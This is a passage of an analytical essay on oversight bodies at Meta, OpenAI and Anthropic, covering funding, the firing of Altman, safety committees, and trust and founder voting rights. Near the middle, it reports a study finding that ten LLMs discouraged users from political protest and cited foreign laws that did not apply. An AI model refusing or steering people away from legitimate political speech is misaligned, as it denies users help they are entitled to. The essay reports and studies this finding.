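The share of the board's recommendations that Meta has implemented varies widely depending on who counts and how. For the third quarter of 2022, the board reported that Meta had fully or partly implemented 27%. Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* claimed 80% of 292 recommendations, but this included those whose feasibility Meta was still assessing. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a running list of its replies, marks a recommendation "complete" even when Meta has implemented it only in part. Partial implementation can mean agreeing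 with the general aim and doing related work.

The board grades Meta's replies separately and can specify in its recommendations what evidence would satisfy it. That evidence is often data that only Meta holds, and the technology newsletter Platformer has reported that Meta does not always hand it over. Many recommendations also require little more than a clear public explanation of an existing rule. The 75% figure shows that Meta takes the process seriously, but it is a poor measure of how often the board made Meta do something the company didn't want to do.

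Some of the effects are easier to see. After the board ruled on Iranian protest posts, Instagram posts containing the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" ("death to Khamenei") rose by 29%. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the company now follows the board's guidance by telling nearly all affected users when it restricts their posts for violating local law. In 2024, after the board criticized its handling of an altered video of Joe Biden, Meta changed how it labels AI-made content. Unlike Axon's board, Meta's survived each of these disagreements with the company. But there is little sign that Meta wanted to keep the old rules or lost much by changing them.

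### Trump, cross-check and the changes of January 2025

The board's best-known case was Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook asked the board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite ones, and gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and let Trump return in early 2023.

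Facebook would probably have been glad to let the board make the final decision. The board refused and made Facebook justify a penalty under Facebook's own rules, which is a real if modest constraint. But Facebook still chose the penalty, and it declined to answer several of the board's questions, including some about how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

The board also lacked information about cross-check, a programme that gave politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before Facebook removed their posts. Although the board had the right to question Facebook, it had learned less about the programme than The Wall Street Journal, which used leaked documents to reveal its scale in September 2021. The board then complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

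In December 2022, the board published a detailed review with 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to adopt 11 in full and 15 in part, according to *Facebook meta cross check program oversight board response*, a copy of an article from The Verge. That is a better result than most advisory boards could show, but it came after a public scandal, so the board doesn't deserve all the credit.

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The bylaws allow Meta to ask the board for advice on a policy but do not require it to. That April the board sharply criticised the changes and asked Meta to assess their effects on LGBTQIA+ people and on populations outside the West, and to remove the word "transgenderism" from its rules. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing the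 feasibility of these steps, and a year later it still listed that as its response.

Meta's rule changes are the strongest evidence against the board. They affected far more people than all the board's rulings combined, and its power to bind Meta played no part in them. On the day it criticized the changes, the board also upheld Meta's decisions to leave up two posts about transgender people, and Platformer wrote that it had given Meta "a pass". Those rulings may have been right under Meta's rules at the time, but they show how a board that applies a company's rules can end up approving the results of changes it opposes.

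### Can rulings on posts check automated moderation?

Observers disagree about what the board could achieve. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the Facebook team that created it, argued in the Yale Law Journal in 2020 that it could set a precedent for users' participation in governing platforms and for a right to fair procedure. That September, activists, academics and journalists formed a rival "Real Facebook Oversight Board" because they thought the official board was too slow and too limited to deal with the harm Facebook might do in that year's US election.

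The legal scholar evelyn douek made a more basic criticism in a 2022 Harvard Law Review article. She argued that it is a mistake to think of content moderation as a series of individual decisions that can each be corrected on appeal, because the choices that matter most come earlier, when a company designs its systems and decides which kinds of error to tolerate.

The board has tried to use its cases to influence those choices. One of its first rulings, in January 2021, concerned a breast cancer awareness post that an automated system had removed for nudity. Facebook restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the board ruled anyway. Its early recommendations included letting users appeal an AI system's decision to a human reviewer. Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (2021) described this as a major operational change that would take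 longer than 30 days to assess.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that cuts to human review had left "skeleton teams", and that AI systems were wrongly removing posts because they missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The board issued 53 case decisions in 2024, which is too few to test a claim about average error rates, and it would need Meta's data to do so.

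The same problem has arisen in election-related cases. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for wrongly acting against the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, and against the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. It asked why cross-check had not covered the No Kings accounts. It also said that Meta had not yet published the measures of its election work's success that the board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election.

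The board's influence over AI-made content looks weaker in 2026 than in 2024. On 8 May Meta answered seven recommendations, mostly about such content, and accepted none in full. It promised to implement three in part and to assess two, said it already did what another asked, and refused to write separate rules for AI-generated content. By September the board was calling Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). The board can still order Meta to remove a particular deepfake, as it did that year in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, its ruling on a video containing hate speech against refugees.

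### Who pays after 2028?

Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust at the start and added $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In one respect the arrangement worked as Schuett and colleagues hoped. When the board criticised Meta, the company could not take back money it had already paid.

In 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. It also reported that staff expected layoffs and that Meta was referring fewer cases. The sources linked the cuts to the cost of Meta's AI infrastructure, and nothing in their account shows that Meta was punishing the board for its criticism in 2025. The cuts may still affect the board's independence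 much as punishment would, because its members know that the company they judge will decide whether the board continues.

On 28 May co-chair Paolo Carozza announced that Meta had provided enough additional money to keep the board running through 2028. His statement, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, gives no amount, but Reuters reported $13 million. If that sum is for 2028 alone, as heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* suggests, it is less than half the yearly minimum that Meta promised in 2024. Carozza thanked Meta for accepting scrutiny that other companies had not. Two months earlier Meta had called the board an "industry-leading model" in its own report, so the cuts cannot be explained by any dissatisfaction Meta had publicly expressed with the board's work.

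The board has looked for work outside Meta, particularly with AI companies. Tolomia, citing Engadget, writes that this would require changes to the board's legal documents and that Meta had not moved forward with the idea. The trust protects the board's existing work, but it also ties the board to Meta, which funds it.

In July 2026 the board published research on AI companies without waiting for an agreement. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (Oversight Board, 2026) tested ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, by asking them for help with political criticism such as protest materials and satire. The models were more likely to advise against protest when the government in question restricted speech. They often cited that country's laws, although the researchers sent the requests from Australia, where those laws do not apply.

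The findings are useful, but the board cannot formally require any of these companies, as AI developers, to respond to them. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) reports that when the study came out, no company besides Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the board.

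## Can a body that chooses the directors restrain an AI company?

Neither Axon's ethics board nor Meta's Oversight Board could dismiss a manager. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI can replace the company's directors, who can in turn replace its chief executive. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of that company's directors. These bodies are not ethics boards in the usual sense, because their main power is over people rather than products. But they exist for the same stated reason, to hold a company to a public purpose, and they have legal power that advisory boards lack. If they also yield when the company resists, weak charters cannot be the main reason other boards have failed.

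OpenAI's board has used its power against management once, when it fired Sam Altman, and the company reversed the decision within days. Anthropic's trust doesn't seem to have publicly used its power against management.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it added a commercial company in 2019, the nonprofit's board controlled both. The board could hire and fire the chief executive, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity, not to investors. By November 2023 the board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft had no seat, although it had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI.

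On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, quit the same day. Over the weekend Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to take the Microsoft jobs unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned.

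Investors also pushed for Altman's return. They were preparing a deal that would have let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the firing put it in doubt. Many who signed the letter therefore had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman. On 21 November OpenAI announced that he would come back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

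The board's legal power worked as written. No court overturned the decision, and the investors could not vote to reverse it. But the directors could not stop employees from leaving, and Microsoft had offered to hire them.

### A dispute about safety, trust or money?

Toner and McCauley gave their explanation in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called on governments to regulate. They also wrote that senior leaders had told the board of a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman. That month, Toner said on a podcast that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released.

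Taylor and Summers, replying for the new board in the same magazine, rejected their predecessors' account and said they had found Altman forthcoming. They relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, completed in March 2024, which found that the old board had fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The lawyers thought that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also noted that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

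The review does not refute the safety argument. Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't oversee safety either, even if no dangerous product caused the quarrel. But the review does make the case less useful as a test, because the directors fired a popular executive without telling the staff why, rather than trying and failing to stop a risky release. If they had published specific grounds, they might have kept some employees on their side, though perhaps not many, given what the employees stood to lose.

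Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, argued in the Harvard Business Review in December 2023 that companies with a social purpose are prone to "amoral drift", a gradual slide towards profit. In his account, keeping investors off the board does not prevent this, because an AI company still needs their capital and needs employees whose pay depends on its value. On this view, a better-prepared OpenAI board would have faced the same pressure. OpenAI's crisis fits the argument well, though a single case can't show that boards always give in.

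### What OpenAI's foundation can do now

OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It therefore kept the power that the old board had used. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

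Critics of Google's council had asked for this kind of authority. But ordinarily at OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee would usually have to overrule the chief executive. It would also need candid information from inside the company. OpenAI may have made that harder to get when it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026.

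The public doesn't know whether the committee has ever stopped a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays until the company met certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had done so, because its proceedings are confidential. No halt seems to have become public since. A confidential halt could protect people as well as a public one, but outsiders can't credit the committee for a halt they don't know about.

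Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The overlap also makes it harder for the foundation to replace the company's board, because many of the foundation's directors would be voting to remove themselves.

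OpenAI has kept a few people out of this position. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He was previously one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

### How Anthropic's trust gets its power

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, when it amended its charter at the close of a funding round. The amendment introduced Class T shares, which only the trust holds. The shares pay nothing and carry no vote on general matters, but they let the trust elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it could elect grew in stages to a majority as time passed and Anthropic raised more money.

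The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees have since elected their successors to one-year terms. They also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by loops (2026), reports that these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trustees cannot veto these actions, but they can ask their directors to oppose them.

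The trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which is an unusual form. Most trusts exist for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. This one exists for the same purpose as the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an essay by lawyers who worked on the design, says the trustees must use their powers for that purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the designers as saying that the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Members of the public, whom the trust is supposed to benefit, apparently can't.

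The argument for the trust starts from a weakness in public benefit corporation law, which requires directors to balance profit against the public good but normally lets stockholders elect them. A director who gives up a lot of profit for safety can expect to lose the seat. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as a way to give directors the accountability and incentives they need to strike the balance at critical moments. The trust can choose directors who will ask the right questions and replace those who don't, so trustees don't have to win an argument with the chief executive over every model. The trust's votes also come from a share it owns, whereas Meta can weaken its Oversight Board by cutting its funding.

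### A majority, then a vacancy

In 2026 directors elected by the trust held four of the seven seats until one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. As loops points out, the charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have won a dispute that split the board along these lines.

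The seat was still empty in late October, five months later. The trustees may have had good reasons to wait, since a stock market listing was approaching, and nobody has reported a tied vote. But after waiting three years for its majority, the trust left it unused while the company prepared for the most important change to its ownership so far.

The trust itself was also short of members. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with the company. But the rule against financial interests loses some of its value if a trustee can move straight into a senior job there.

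The four trustees in October were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. They have a lot of experience with large institutions, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". That matters more if the trustees are supposed to notice a danger that management has played down than if they only need to pick good directors.

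### The founders' votes after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, sets out who would control the company and divides the common stock into five classes. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) describes who holds each class.

| Holder | Class | Voting power |
| --- | --- | --- |
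| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, through a joint company | F | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors |
| Public investors | A | One vote per share, too few to outvote the founders |
| Business partners, including Amazon and Google | N | None, except where the law requires it |
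| Employees | E | A vote on a few limited matters |

The founders had no extra votes before this. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the purpose was to insulate them from outside shareholders. That helps the trust because investors who want faster growth can't elect three hostile directors or push through a proposal. But it also means the trust's main counterweight is now the people who run the company rather than a scattered group of stockholders.

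Vonk reports that the founders' extra voting power will pass to ordinary shareholders once fewer than three of them remain in the joint company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Until then, the trust has less control than four seats out of seven suggests.

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four directors, who holds a "designated" seat. The committee can also refuse the removal of that director if the trust doesn't allege misconduct. Anthropic's employees then decide by a vote. The trust can fill three seats without this check, one short of a majority.

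Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but Anthropic is using an exemption for "controlled companies", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board seats. In effect, the trust's power over the board allows her to help decide whether to contest one of the trust's choices.

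A staff vote may not be a fair way to settle such a dispute, because the outcome could affect employees' jobs and the value of their shares. OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive in 2023. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, so its employees could behave differently, particularly if the trust explained itself better than OpenAI's board did.

### Can founders and staff overrule the trust?

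Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The procedure for the designated director would let them do that for one seat. Abolishing the trust or taking away its other seats would be far more serious, and sceptics have worried about this from the start.

Anthropic said in 2023 that "failsafe" provisions would allow sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. The designers defended this as protection against trustees who misuse their position, a reasonable concern when five people choose their own successors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that a check on profit is weak if the people who profit can remove it. At the time, nobody outside the company knew how large the majorities were or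 who held the shares.

Later documents clarified some of this. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, found that one route to overriding the trust under an earlier charter required the agreement of a majority of the founders' voting stock and a majority of the company's early preferred stock, among other conditions. Outside investors therefore could not have used it without the founders. Anthropic had changed the charter again by September 2026. In the new version, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the secret trust agreement.

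On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" among them, so the trust agreement now appears to be public. This is a real gain in openness, though it took a stock market listing to achieve it.

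Mowshowitz's claim is one commentator's interpretation, and how worrying it is depends on the majorities those documents require. If the founders need the support of only most employees, they could probably win a dispute that the staff saw as a threat to the company. The trust is much safer if they also need the support of most outside investors. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very hard to change because several parties have to agree. But the founders are one of those parties, and the trust would be opposing management in the cases that matter most.

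### Has the trust ever opposed management?

There seems to be no public case of Anthropic's trust restraining the company. The trust has elected directors, and trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, but none of that advice is known to have made the company give up something it wanted. Anthropic did at first hold back a model from wide release because it could find and exploit security flaws, but nothing public connects that decision to the trust. The founders cite the decision in a letter to investors as an example of their willingness to move slowly.

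Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, ends with a commentary by the trust, which gives the trustees a place to disagree in public. It is an awkward place for a serious complaint because the company publishes the report, but regular commentaries would let readers notice if the trust suddenly stopped commenting or changed its tone.

The trust could show real power by, for example, removing a director who had approved a dangerous release, or its directors could do so by voting down a plan of Dario Amodei's and keeping their seats. It is less clear that such a vote would ever come up. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to leave release decisions to the board. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors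 elected by the trust, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. OpenAI's committee has a weaker claim to independence from the company's finances, but it has written power to block a particular model.

Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees' choice of directors is a similar gamble, because the directors would have to be willing to dismiss a founder even though the staff might leave too.
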